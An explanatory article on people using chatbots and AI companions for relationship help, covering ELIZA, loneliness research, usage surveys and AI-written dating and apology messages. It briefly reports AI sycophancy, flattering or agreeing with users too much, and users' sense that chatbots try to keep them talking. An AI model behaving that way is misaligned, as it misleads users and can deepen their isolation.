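# Using AI to manage personal relationships, and what relying on it does to people

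## What does it mean to manage relationships with AI?

Managing relationships with AI means using artificial intelligence systems, mostly chatbots, for help in getting along with other people. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for personal matters as well as work. AI companions, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are chatbots designed or mainly used for friendship, romance or emotional companionship.

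An AI system can play three roles in a person's relationships. As a writer, it drafts or suggests what one person says to another. As an adviser, it interprets other people's behaviour and recommends how to respond. As a confidant or companion, it is the other party in the relationship.

### One evening, three roles

In an invented example, Ruth and her partner Tom have quarrelled about money, and Tom has gone to his brother's for the night. At nine o'clock Ruth opens the chatbot she uses at work and asks it to make her apology sound less defensive. She changes two words of the draft and sends it. Tom answers that they can talk tomorrow. Ruth pastes his message into the chat and asks whether he is still angry, and then whether it was reasonable of him to walk out over a credit card bill. By half past eleven she has stopped asking about Tom and types that she always ends up on her own. The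 chatbot replies kindly, and she keeps talking to it until one.

Ruth used the same app with the same settings all evening, but Tom's role changed. At nine he received a message that he took to be in her own words. At ten the system assessed his conduct in the quarrel from Ruth's account alone. By midnight he was no longer involved, and Ruth was talking to the system when she might otherwise have talked to him or her sister.

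Before ChatGPT existed, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defined the term in its title as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. Such tools may correct spelling or write a whole message, and they need varying amounts of supervision. Some let the sender pick from suggested replies, while future tools could chat with an online date almost unattended. A tool can also work for the receiver, for instance by estimating whether the sender is lying.

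Ruth's apology and her question about what Tom's message meant both fit the definition. Her last hour falls outside it, because Hancock and colleagues treat conversations with bots that represent nobody as a neighbouring field. That division is sensible for research but works poorly for classifying people, since a survey that sorted its respondents into companion users and everyone else would misplace Ruth for part of the evening.

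### From ELIZA to chatbots with memory

People began confiding in chatbots about their relationships almost as soon as chatbots existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The sample conversation in his paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) begins with a user complaining about men and soon turns to her boyfriend.

ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a template belonging to the most important one it found. For the sentence "It seems that you hate me", the template matches "you", then any number of words, then "me". The program drops the opening, keeps the words between the two pronouns, and puts them into a stock question, which yields "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would have worked the same way. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something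 the user had said earlier. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend making her come there.

Weizenbaum modeled the program on a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back, because a psychiatrist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in saying so. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

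Joseph Weizenbaum let students and colleagues try his chatbot, ELIZA. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, they confessed problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked. The famous case is his secretary, who had watched him build it for months. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces the story to Weizenbaum's publications of 1967 and 1976. In the later one, he concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Other writers later called the tendency to read understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect. It is a case of anthropomorphism, attributing human feelings, thoughts or character to a machine.

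As evidence, all this is thin. It consists of one man's anecdotes, and Berry and Ciston found several versions of the famous dialogue in the archives, with signs that Weizenbaum tidied it up and probably drew on more than one conversation. (They also wondered whether the secretary was a composite, but reported in August 2024 that they were fairly sure of her name.)

The diagnosis is also open to dispute. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that he outlined such experiments but never ran them. On this account, the illusion doesn't require delusion, because people constantly interpret what they hear, usually on partial evidence, and ELIZA's users were doing the same. This reading seems better, but it is less comforting. If ordinary interpretation produces the illusion, then knowing that the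 other party is a program, as the secretary did, may offer little protection.

Companies began offering AI companions in the 2010s. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Replika followed in 2017, with a website that promised "the AI companion who cares". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It could discuss almost any subject, whereas ELIZA could only rephrase what the user had typed. Developers have since added spoken conversation and memory that carries over between sessions. Memory had long been the weak point, and *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes Replika users who complained of having to coach their companions to remember their names.

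Weizenbaum wrote that an ELIZA with a model of the user's beliefs would detect rationalisations and contradictions, and that talking to it "would often turn into arguments". Today's chatbots are far better placed to detect contradictions, but researchers worry about the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case deserves. Sycophancy matters most when the AI acts as an adviser, because Tom is not there to object.

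### Why a chatbot can feel understanding

Smith and colleagues apply the intimacy process model, which comes from psychologists who study close relationships, to chatbots. In this model, intimacy starts with self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal thoughts, feelings or facts about oneself. Closeness grows if the other party's response makes the discloser feel understood, validated and cared for. Because this depends on how the discloser perceives the response, not on what goes on inside the listener, a program can in principle produce that feeling.

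Ruth's midnight conversation meets the conditions fairly well. The chatbot answers within seconds, while her sister is asleep, and restates what she has typed in words close to her own. Some companion chatbots also mirror the user's personality. AutoPal, for example, becomes more extroverted in its replies once a user mentions being an extrovert. Ruth's chatbot cannot get bored and does not have to get up for work. She also owes it nothing, whereas a friend who listened until one in the morning would have some claim on her time.

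People open up under these conditions. In one experiment reviewed by Smith and colleagues, participants told a secret to either a person or a chatbot, and coders found no difference in how intimate the disclosures were. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak separated a message's actual source from the source its recipient believed it had. AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, though the humans were untrained, according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school. But recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI.

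The AI label weakens people's emotional response, but evidently does not stop them from becoming attached. Smith and colleagues report a proposed two-stage model that could explain this. People first process the exchange automatically, as they would any humanlike speech, then reflect that they are talking to a machine, which dampens the feeling. Lonely users may skip the reflection. Others seem to hold both attitudes at once, like the Replika user who knew that "she's an AI and this is an app" and was happy with her anyway.

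But agreeable attention has limits. In one experiment, participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or Replika. The Replika conversations had the most positive tone, yet participants liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that being chosen matters, and Replika, unlike a person, could not have preferred other company. They add that people also benefit from giving support, which a partner without needs gives them little chance to do. The wider evidence is divided. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite some studies in which people found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate, and others in which people responded to it in earnest.

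### Loneliness and how researchers measure it

Much of the research is about whether chatbots make people more or less lonely. The World Health Organization defines loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) defines social isolation as an objective lack of connections and estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide.

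Loneliness and social isolation overlap only partly. *Disentangling social isolation, loneliness, and later-life cognitive function for older adults* uses data on 30,421 older Americans whom the Health and Retirement Study followed between 2004 and 2018. Of those who reported being lonely, 55% were also relatively isolated, compared with 26% of those who were not lonely. In the Swedish surveys in *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, the correlation between the two was 0.26 to 0.37, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.3, one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. All these people were older adults, so the exact figures may not carry over to a twenty-year-old with a companion app, but the distinction does. Ruth lives with Tom and is not isolated, but she is lonely tonight. A chatbot might ease her loneliness without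 adding any human contact, or while reducing it.

Researchers measure loneliness by questionnaire. The long form is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions in the version that *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* uses. Each answer scores from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"), and nine items are reverse-scored, so totals run from 20 to 80. Large surveys often use only three questions, about how often people feel left out, feel isolated from others, and feel that they lack companionship. Each answer scores 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study, counted anyone with 5 or more as lonely. Many papers call this short form a UCLA scale too, but its proper name is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, according to a 2025 correction to *Measuring loneliness* (2018),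 guidance from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

None of the three questions contains the word "lonely", and wording affects how many people are counted as lonely. The Health Foundation's *The missing lonely*, which uses British household data, reports that direct questions alone identify 9% of people as lonely, and that adding indirect questions raises the figure to 13%. Two studies of chatbot users can therefore disagree because their questions differ. On the short scale, a one-point drop can mean that a single answer moved from "some of the time" to "hardly ever".

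### How to read the studies

In a survey, people answer questions, often only once, and their answers can show how common something is and which things tend to occur together. A longitudinal study measures the same people at least twice, so it can show which change came first. A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, such as using a chatbot or keeping a diary. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition.

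Experiments often report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale is 10 points, a d of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points between the groups' averages. With normally distributed scores, a random member of the better-off group would score better than a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

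Surveys and longitudinal studies more often report a standardised coefficient, β. It is how many standard deviations one measure differs by, on average, when another is one standard deviation higher, usually with things like age and sex held constant. If the β between chatbot use and loneliness is 0.10, people one standard deviation higher in use score about 1 point higher on the same scale. A reader can't tell from β alone whether the use caused the loneliness.

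A made-up example shows how badly this selection problem can mislead. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on anybody. If 40% of the lonely people try one, compared with 10% of the rest, there will be 190 users, of whom 120 (63%) are lonely. Among the 810 non-users, 180 (22%) are lonely. Loneliness would be almost three times as common among users, which could be misreported as evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

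Studies that follow people over time can account for how lonely they were at the start, but later events may still affect both loneliness and chatbot use. A break-up, for example, may make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk more with a chatbot. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but researchers can't assign volunteers to a three-year romantic relationship with an AI companion as they can assign them to chat for fifteen minutes a day. The results also depend on the comparison, since a chatbot may do well against sitting alone and less well against a phone call to a friend.

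Selection bias can also make chatbots look better than they are. In a survey of 101 Replika users that Smith and colleagues cite, respondents reported feeling closer to Replika than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. The survey covered current users, so it missed people who had lost interest and deleted the app. When other researchers followed new Replika users for two weeks, average daily use fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day on.

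## How many people do this, and for what?

About one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and about one in 25 uses one for companionship. These figures, from the nonpartisan polling organisation Pew Research Center, are probably the most reliable for adults. Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 found 27%, 35% and, for Britain, 59%. The results differ mostly because the surveys counted different things.

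### What American adults report

Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half (49%) used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among those users, 20% used them for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, or 10% and 4% of all adults. Far more adults used them to search for information (42%) or for fun (25%).

Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support: 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). This is partly because older people use chatbots less for everything, but a gap remains among chatbot users, with roughly 30% of those under 30 seeking emotional support, compared with 9% of those 65 and over.

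A May 2026 survey by Elon University, in North Carolina, and the polling firm YouGov covered a wider range of uses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the report from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes people as "AI companion users" if they use chatbots at least occasionally and have done so in the past six months for any of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play or romantic chat. That group makes up 27% of internet-using adults, and 1,000 of its members answered the full questionnaire. The label is misleading, and "social or emotional users" would be better, because few of them rely on products sold as companions. In the detailed results, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 54% use ChatGPT most and 1% use Character.AI most.

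How many of them see AI as a friend depends on how the pollsters asked. Early in the questionnaire, 45% said AI was just a tool, 38% said it was mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. When pollsters asked directly, much later, whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. By then they had answered dozens of questions about their feelings towards AI, which may have made some of them more likely to say yes. Most (59%) would rather talk with friends or family, while 11% would rather talk with AI.

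About half of respondents (51%) agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. After a conversation, 65% felt comforted at least sometimes and 16% felt worse at least sometimes. Twenty-nine percent had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, and 26% about problems at work. While 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. One respondent vents to ChatGPT, and never to friends, about arguments with a boyfriend over sex. Another, who is autistic, uses AI to interpret conversations and plan replies. A third tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from a therapist for fear of forced hospital treatment.

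Of the same people, 35% said that AI sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% that it seems to want to keep them talking, and 15% that it makes them feel less in touch with reality. Daily users were more likely to say that it agrees too much (39%) than people who use chatbots a few times a year (23%). These figures could be too low, because people can only report flattery that they notice, and those who are losing touch with reality may not realize it.

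*Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports the highest American figure, despite its title. The survey company Verasight polled 1,000 adults on one day in May 2026 and found that 35% had used an AI companion app: 10% once, 17% several times and 8% frequently.

### Why 4%, 10%, 27% and 35% can all be right

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
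| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Internet-using US adults | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Verasight | US adults | Has ever used an AI companion app, even once | 35% |

Entertainment accounts for much of the 27%. Two-thirds of Elon's group (66%) had used AI to entertain themselves, by far the most common of the seven purposes. Taken individually, the other purposes give results close to Pew's. In Elon's group, 38% had used AI for personal advice, or about 10% of internet-using adults, and 20% had used it when lonely, or about 5%. A quarter of Pew's respondents use chatbots for fun, so at least that many would count as companion users if entertainment qualified.

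Small changes in wording can matter as much. Of the 1,000 people Elon surveyed, 20% ticked loneliness on a list of recent uses, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Some respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, which researchers call acquiescence bias, so the lower figure is probably safer to use.

The estimates also cover different periods. Pew asks "Do you ever use" a chatbot, which is about present habits, while Verasight asks "Have you ever used" one. Someone who tried Replika in 2023 and deleted it a week later would count toward Verasight's 35% but not Pew's 4%.

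That can't be the whole explanation, because frequent users alone make up 8% of adults in Verasight's survey, twice Pew's figure for companionship, and only 3% of Pew's respondents use the companion app Character.AI. Verasight's question didn't name any products, so some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

The surveys also differ in who takes part. Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone. Elon's percentage leaves out people who are offline, and Verasight combines random recruitment with online targeting. Online samples may contain too many keen users of technology. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in another Elon survey from May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% used chatbots at all, and adoption is unlikely to have grown that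 fast. Pew's sample is also imperfect, because its cumulative response rate was 3% after refusals and dropouts at every stage of recruitment.

So the figures are compatible, but some are more reliable than others. About 4% or 5% of American adults seem to use chatbots for company, and about 10% for emotional support or advice. The 27% is a fair estimate of a much looser category, while the 35% is weak evidence of how many people use companion apps now.

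### Outside the United States

In November 2025, a team led from Leiden University surveyed 4,641 people in six European countries and the United States. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.9% of them had used chatbots for emotional support. The share was about 20% in France, 21% in the Netherlands, 25% in Germany, 29% in Italy, 49% in Spain and 59% in the UK. In the United States it was 31.5%, three times Pew's figure.

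The definition again explains part of this, because participants read before answering that emotional support included managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection. Among those who said they had used chatbots this way, 49% did so to manage stress and anxiety, 45% partly out of curiosity and 30% for help with relationships. Only 17.6% wanted companionship to combat loneliness, or about 5% of the whole sample, which is close to the American figures.

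The ranking of countries may be unreliable. Amat-Lefort and colleagues set a quota of 200 people per country, and every country had between 184 and 200 users, while the number of non-users ranged from 128 in the UK to 750 in France. Apparently the panel company kept recruiting until it had enough users. If so, the overall figure of 28.9% gives more weight to countries where users were hard to find. A plain average of the seven national rates is 33%. The researchers also warn that panel members may differ from the general population, and that they identified users with a single question, which people may interpret differently across languages and cultures.

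Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* also invited users to paste in their latest request for support. A common type was "I'm having issues with my partner, what should I do?" But of the 731 people who pasted something, only 267 supplied a message about mental wellbeing or relationships. The rest sent questions about physical health, work or general knowledge, filler text, or refusals. Some were probably protecting their privacy. Others may have interpreted "emotional support" loosely when they said they used AI for it.

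All these adults live in North America or Western Europe. A Gallup survey in 16 countries included Japan, but it covered only people aged 15 to 22. A third of them had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

### What company logs add

AI companies can measure what people type without relying on what they remember or admit. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company uses software to sort samples of their messages into categories. By June 2026, "self-expression" made up 9% of all messages, more than double its share in August 2024, Newsday reports. This category includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection.

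Part of the rise in self-expression reflects a general shift toward non-work messages, which grew from about half of the total to 70% over the same period. Assuming self-expression is nearly all non-work, that shift alone would have raised its share by about 40%. Its share more than doubled, so people must also have devoted a larger part of their non-work messages to it.

OpenAI's 9% and Pew's 10% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many users write about personal matters. Suppose that every user sends 100 messages a month. Self-expression would make up 9% of messages if each user sent nine about personal matters, but also if nine users in 100 wrote about nothing else and the other 91 never did.

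The category is also broader than emotional support. In OpenAI's 2025 usage study, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The same study put "expressing" at 11%, but this measures the user's intent, not the topic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. A request for relationship advice would therefore count as self-expression by topic and "asking" by intent. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of Claude users seek personal guidance uses another definition.

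Ruth's evening shows what such counts can miss. Her request for a less defensive apology would probably be counted as writing, although she was trying to repair a relationship. Her midnight conversation would count as personal, but the log would not show that she had a sister she could have called, or how she felt the next morning. OpenAI's published data also cover only individual ChatGPT accounts, so they would no longer include Ruth if she moved to Replika. Some of the company's series, including those in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026), also exclude users under 18.

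Surveys can reach people who use several chatbots or none, and can ask them about loneliness, friends and regrets. But the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who asks for a recipe and ends up talking about their divorce may not remember the exchange as emotional support, and someone who spends every evening with an AI girlfriend may not want to tell a pollster. A yes-or-no question also counts a person who has one conversation a month the same as a person who talks for four hours a day. The most useful studies would ask people how they are doing and, with their consent, compare their answers with their chat logs.

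### What the public thinks

Americans view this use less favorably than the users themselves do. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% said the reverse. Another 14% said neither, and 27% were not sure. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people* reports similar opinions on depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and a more even split on stress (29% hurt, 22% help).

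In the Elon survey that Rainie and Anderson describe, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and a majority of respondents who used AI for social or emotional purposes also predicted more isolation and loneliness. These are predictions about other people, and most of those who made them have never used a chatbot for company. When Pew asked chatbot users in February about their own relationships, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt those relationships, 15% said they hurt and 13% said they helped.

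## What happens when AI writes to dates, partners and friends?

Pew asked chatbot users about their own relationships, so its results cover only their side. The people who receive AI-written messages often don't know that a chatbot helped. Senders mostly feel that AI lets them say what they mean. Recipients who find out tend to think less of the sender, and the lack of effort seems to bother them more than the wording.

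### From opening lines to apologies

A person looking for a date can use AI at every stage. A chatbot can draft the profile, then an opening line for a particular match. When the match replies, the user can paste in the reply, or upload a screenshot of the whole conversation, and ask what to write next. Scientific American describes "wingman apps" built for this purpose, such as Rizz and Winggg. According to the Associated Press (2026), daters who use AI do so most often to draft messages and interpret the ones they receive.

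A Guardian interview quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, shows how detailed the help can be. Rich, 32, had swapped social media handles with someone in a bar on a Friday night. ChatGPT recommended waiting until mid-morning on Monday to send a message. It then drafted a greeting with a blank for a small moment they had shared, "if you've got one". Rich went back and forth with it over the wording, and said that using ChatGPT doesn't guarantee success.

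People call this chatfishing, after catfishing, in which someone invents a whole identity. A chatfisher's identity is real, and the photographs may be too, but AI writes the messages.

People in settled relationships use the same tools. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026, including 62 first-person accounts by users and 26 by partners on the receiving end. Users asked for apologies, break-up texts and gentler ways to complain. One was sorry but, like Ruth, couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Others wrote the message themselves and had ChatGPT check whether it sounded cold. A few weren't yet sure what they felt, like the user who couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked them a question.

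Wang and Luppi distinguish having a feeling from what they call articulation labor, the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in. A chatbot can do only the articulation labor. But choosing the words means guessing how the partner will react, so the chatbot also ends up interpreting the partner. If its help goes beyond correcting spelling and the user doesn't tell the partner, the couple becomes a "covert triad", in which what looks like a conversation between two people has a third participant that only one of them knows about.

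### How common is it?

The best-known figures come from Match, which sells dating services, and the Kinsey Institute, which studies sexuality and relationships. In 2025 they found that 26% of US singles had used AI to help with their dating lives. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this share rose by more than 300% in a year, which would mean that at most about 6.5% had done so the year before.

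Even the group that percentage describes is unclear. Global Dating Insights' *AI Usage In Dating Jumps 300%, But Its Limitations Are Important* gives it as singles aged 18 to 39. If so, the share among all singles is probably lower, since older people use chatbots less. The same trade site reports that nearly half of the respondents viewed AI negatively in romance. Match paid for the research, and its parent company wants to put generative AI into its apps, according to PsyPost's *Experts warn of an intimate authenticity crisis as AI enters the dating*. It therefore benefits if AI-assisted dating looks normal, so the negative answers are easier to believe than the reported steep growth.

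A German survey not funded by a dating company found a similar level of use. In early 2025 the industry association Bitkom polled 1,006 people aged 16 and over, not all of whom used dating platforms. Among those who did, 19% had used AI text to help with phrasing in a chat, according to The Star's *Is using AI in online dating helping or harming the search* (2025). The survey also found that 18% had used AI to create or improve profile pictures, and the two groups may overlap.

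### Why effort matters

A thoughtful message is evidence of care partly because it takes the sender time and effort. People who care are more willing to make that effort, so the recipient can learn something about how much the sender cares just from receiving the message.

When AI removes the effort of writing a thoughtful message, the message can stop being evidence that the sender cares, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people might write to a woman on a dating app. Half of them care about getting to know her and half are indifferent, so before any message arrives she should put the chance that a given person cares at 50%. Without AI, 60% of the caring people and 20% of the indifferent ones write something thoughtful. She receives 80 thoughtful messages, 60 of them from people who care, so a thoughtful message raises the chance to 75%. With AI, 90% of each group send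 one, and the chance stays at 50%.

| Who uses AI | Thoughtful messages from 100 caring people | Thoughtful messages from 100 indifferent people | Chance that the sender of one cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Half of each group | 75 | 55 | 58% |
| Everybody | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The middle row matters most for people who never use AI. If the recipient can't tell who used it, she has to discount every good message, so someone who spent half an hour writing their own gets the same 58% as everyone else.

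Some caring people gain, however. Without AI, 40 of the 100 fail to write anything thoughtful, perhaps because they are shy or are writing in a second language. The recipient can't tell them apart from 80 indifferent people, and so puts their chance of caring at 33%. With AI, 30 of the 40 send a good message, and the recipient's estimate for them rises to 50%. Much of the quarrel over AI in dating is between these 30 and the people who wrote thoughtful messages without AI, for whom the estimate fell from 75%.

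A thoughtful message becomes weaker evidence that the sender cares only because indifferent people start sending such messages too. If AI raised the share of caring people who send one to 90% and left the share of indifferent people at 20%, the chance that the sender cares would be 82%, higher than before. The argument also assumes that recipients know how common AI use is, and many apparently don't.

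### What experiments find

The early evidence predates the widespread use of chatbots for personal messages. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) studied the greetings in Airbnb hosts' profiles and found that people trusted hosts less if they believed, or even suspected, that AI had written the greetings. They called this the "replicant effect". Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer, and found that these changed the language people used and how often they wrote.

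Neither finding settles whether people take AI help as a bad sign or merely as no sign at all. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, designed two studies to find out. In one, 119 people imagined getting a text from a friend, John, after a neighbourhood event had drawn harsh criticism. John either apologised or blamed them. ChatGPT had in fact written all the messages, but only half of the participants saw a label disclosing AI help. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

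score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

This is the same calculation as in the table, but with ratings instead of head counts. A score of 0.5 means that the message reveals nothing about whether John is warm or cold. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The match with the invented numbers is a coincidence, but the effort argument does predict the drop. With the label, the apology stopped being evidence of warmth but did not become evidence of coldness. The blaming message also became less revealing, moving from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change was not statistically significant.

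In the other study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7. The label lowered his average from 5.59 to 4.76 when he said thank you and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised, both large effects (Cohen's d of roughly 0.9 and 1.3). When he boasted or blamed, his averages rose slightly with the label, but not significantly. So AI help seems to weaken whatever a message would have shown about the sender, good or bad.

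John's competence rating did drop, though, from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages. When Khadpe and colleagues asked participants why he had used AI, 73 of the 145 coded reasons were that he needed help finding the words, and only nine reflected on his character. Participants might judge a husband more harshly than an imaginary friend from a neighbourhood committee.

Effort also seems to matter in closer relationships. In a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants thought that people who turned to AI for a personal message had made less effort, which could lower satisfaction with the relationship. Satisfaction did not differ significantly whether the advice came from AI or a human, so the problem may be outside help in general. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that University of Kent psychologists ran six studies with nearly 4,000 people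 in Britain and found that using AI drew the harshest judgments for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, whose main purpose is to show that the writer means them.

All those penalties depend on the recipient knowing or suspecting that the sender used AI. University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes an experiment that compared people who knew a message was AI-generated, people who believed a person had written it, and people who were told nothing about who wrote it. The first group called the sender lazy and insincere. Those told nothing were as favourable as those who believed a person had written the message. How much participants used AI themselves made little or no difference to their judgments.

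In the illustration, most recipients still give 75% to a message that may deserve 50%. This puts honest senders at a disadvantage, because they lose credit by admitting the help that others get full credit for hiding. Wang and Luppi note, citing an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026), that brief disclosure makes up for only part of the loss in perceived effort and authenticity.

AI does well when its messages are judged on the text alone. *'Hey Siri, Help Me Get a Date'* (Caplan, 2026) describes a study by David Roaché of Christopher Newport University and colleagues, including Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University. They had 168 adults ask someone out by text, either writing the message alone, editing an AI draft or having AI write it. Independent judges found the AI messages more effective, friendlier and more explicit than the human ones. A typical human message proposed dinner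 at the weekend and offered to pay, while an AI message proposed coffee or dinner and added that the sender had been thinking about getting to know the other person better.

An "effective" text was one that made clear the sender wanted to spend time together, and nobody had to accept or refuse an actual date. If everyone can produce the line about getting to know someone better, it will soon convey much less. Roaché himself recommends editing the AI's draft, partly because a date may be disappointed when the person they meet doesn't sound like the texts.

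Experiments on attraction have had mixed results on how much it matters whether text is labelled as human or AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI replies created more closeness than human ones at a first meeting, but only when they were labelled as human. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), 307 people saw ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile, all written by AI. Labelling the answers as human or AI made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest, which depended instead on how good and how human the answers seemed. The label may have mattered less here because profile answers are written for anyone who reads them, so a reader has less reason to feel cheated than someone who receives an AI-written apology.

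### How senders and recipients see it

Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University in Germany, interviewed dating-app users for *The Cyrano effect* (2026), named after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters. According to the university's *Love at first prompt?*, he interviewed 23 users who had AI write profiles or messages and 22 who suspected or knew that a match had done so.

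Most of the senders did not think they were cheating. One, who called herself "great in person but terrible at texting", said that she froze in front of an empty text box and that AI translated thoughts she already had. A non-native speaker wanted to be judged on personality rather than phrasing. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity", meaning that a message is authentic if it matches the sender's inner self, whoever wrote the words. Other senders considered early dating a numbers game and wanted to get to the real conversation faster, according to Blockchain Research Lab, which Ante co-founded.

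Recipients said they felt violated or duped. One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that her words were scripted. Many began watching for generic compliments and replies that came too fast. Some planted a typo or slang to see whether the match would copy it. People who simply write well also come under suspicion, as in the middle row of the table.

The senders' own trouble came later, before the first date. They had used AI to seem witty and confident and now had to seem that way without it. One compared this to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. People who pass off AI wording as their own often feel guilty, according to NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026).

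Finding out that a partner used AI can be worse in a long relationship, because there is more to reinterpret. In one post from Wang and Luppi's collection, a wife learns that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology of the past several months. Another woman asks whether he couldn't have put "even a LITTLE soul into the apology". Bad reactions to disclosure far outnumber good ones in this collection, but Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which are more likely to find upset partners than contented ones.

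Some partners took it well. One wife was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided it meant he cared, and it started some difficult conversations they needed to have. Another couple, stuck in an argument about chores, switched on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate what each said for the other. Both could hear it, so neither had any AI use to disclose.

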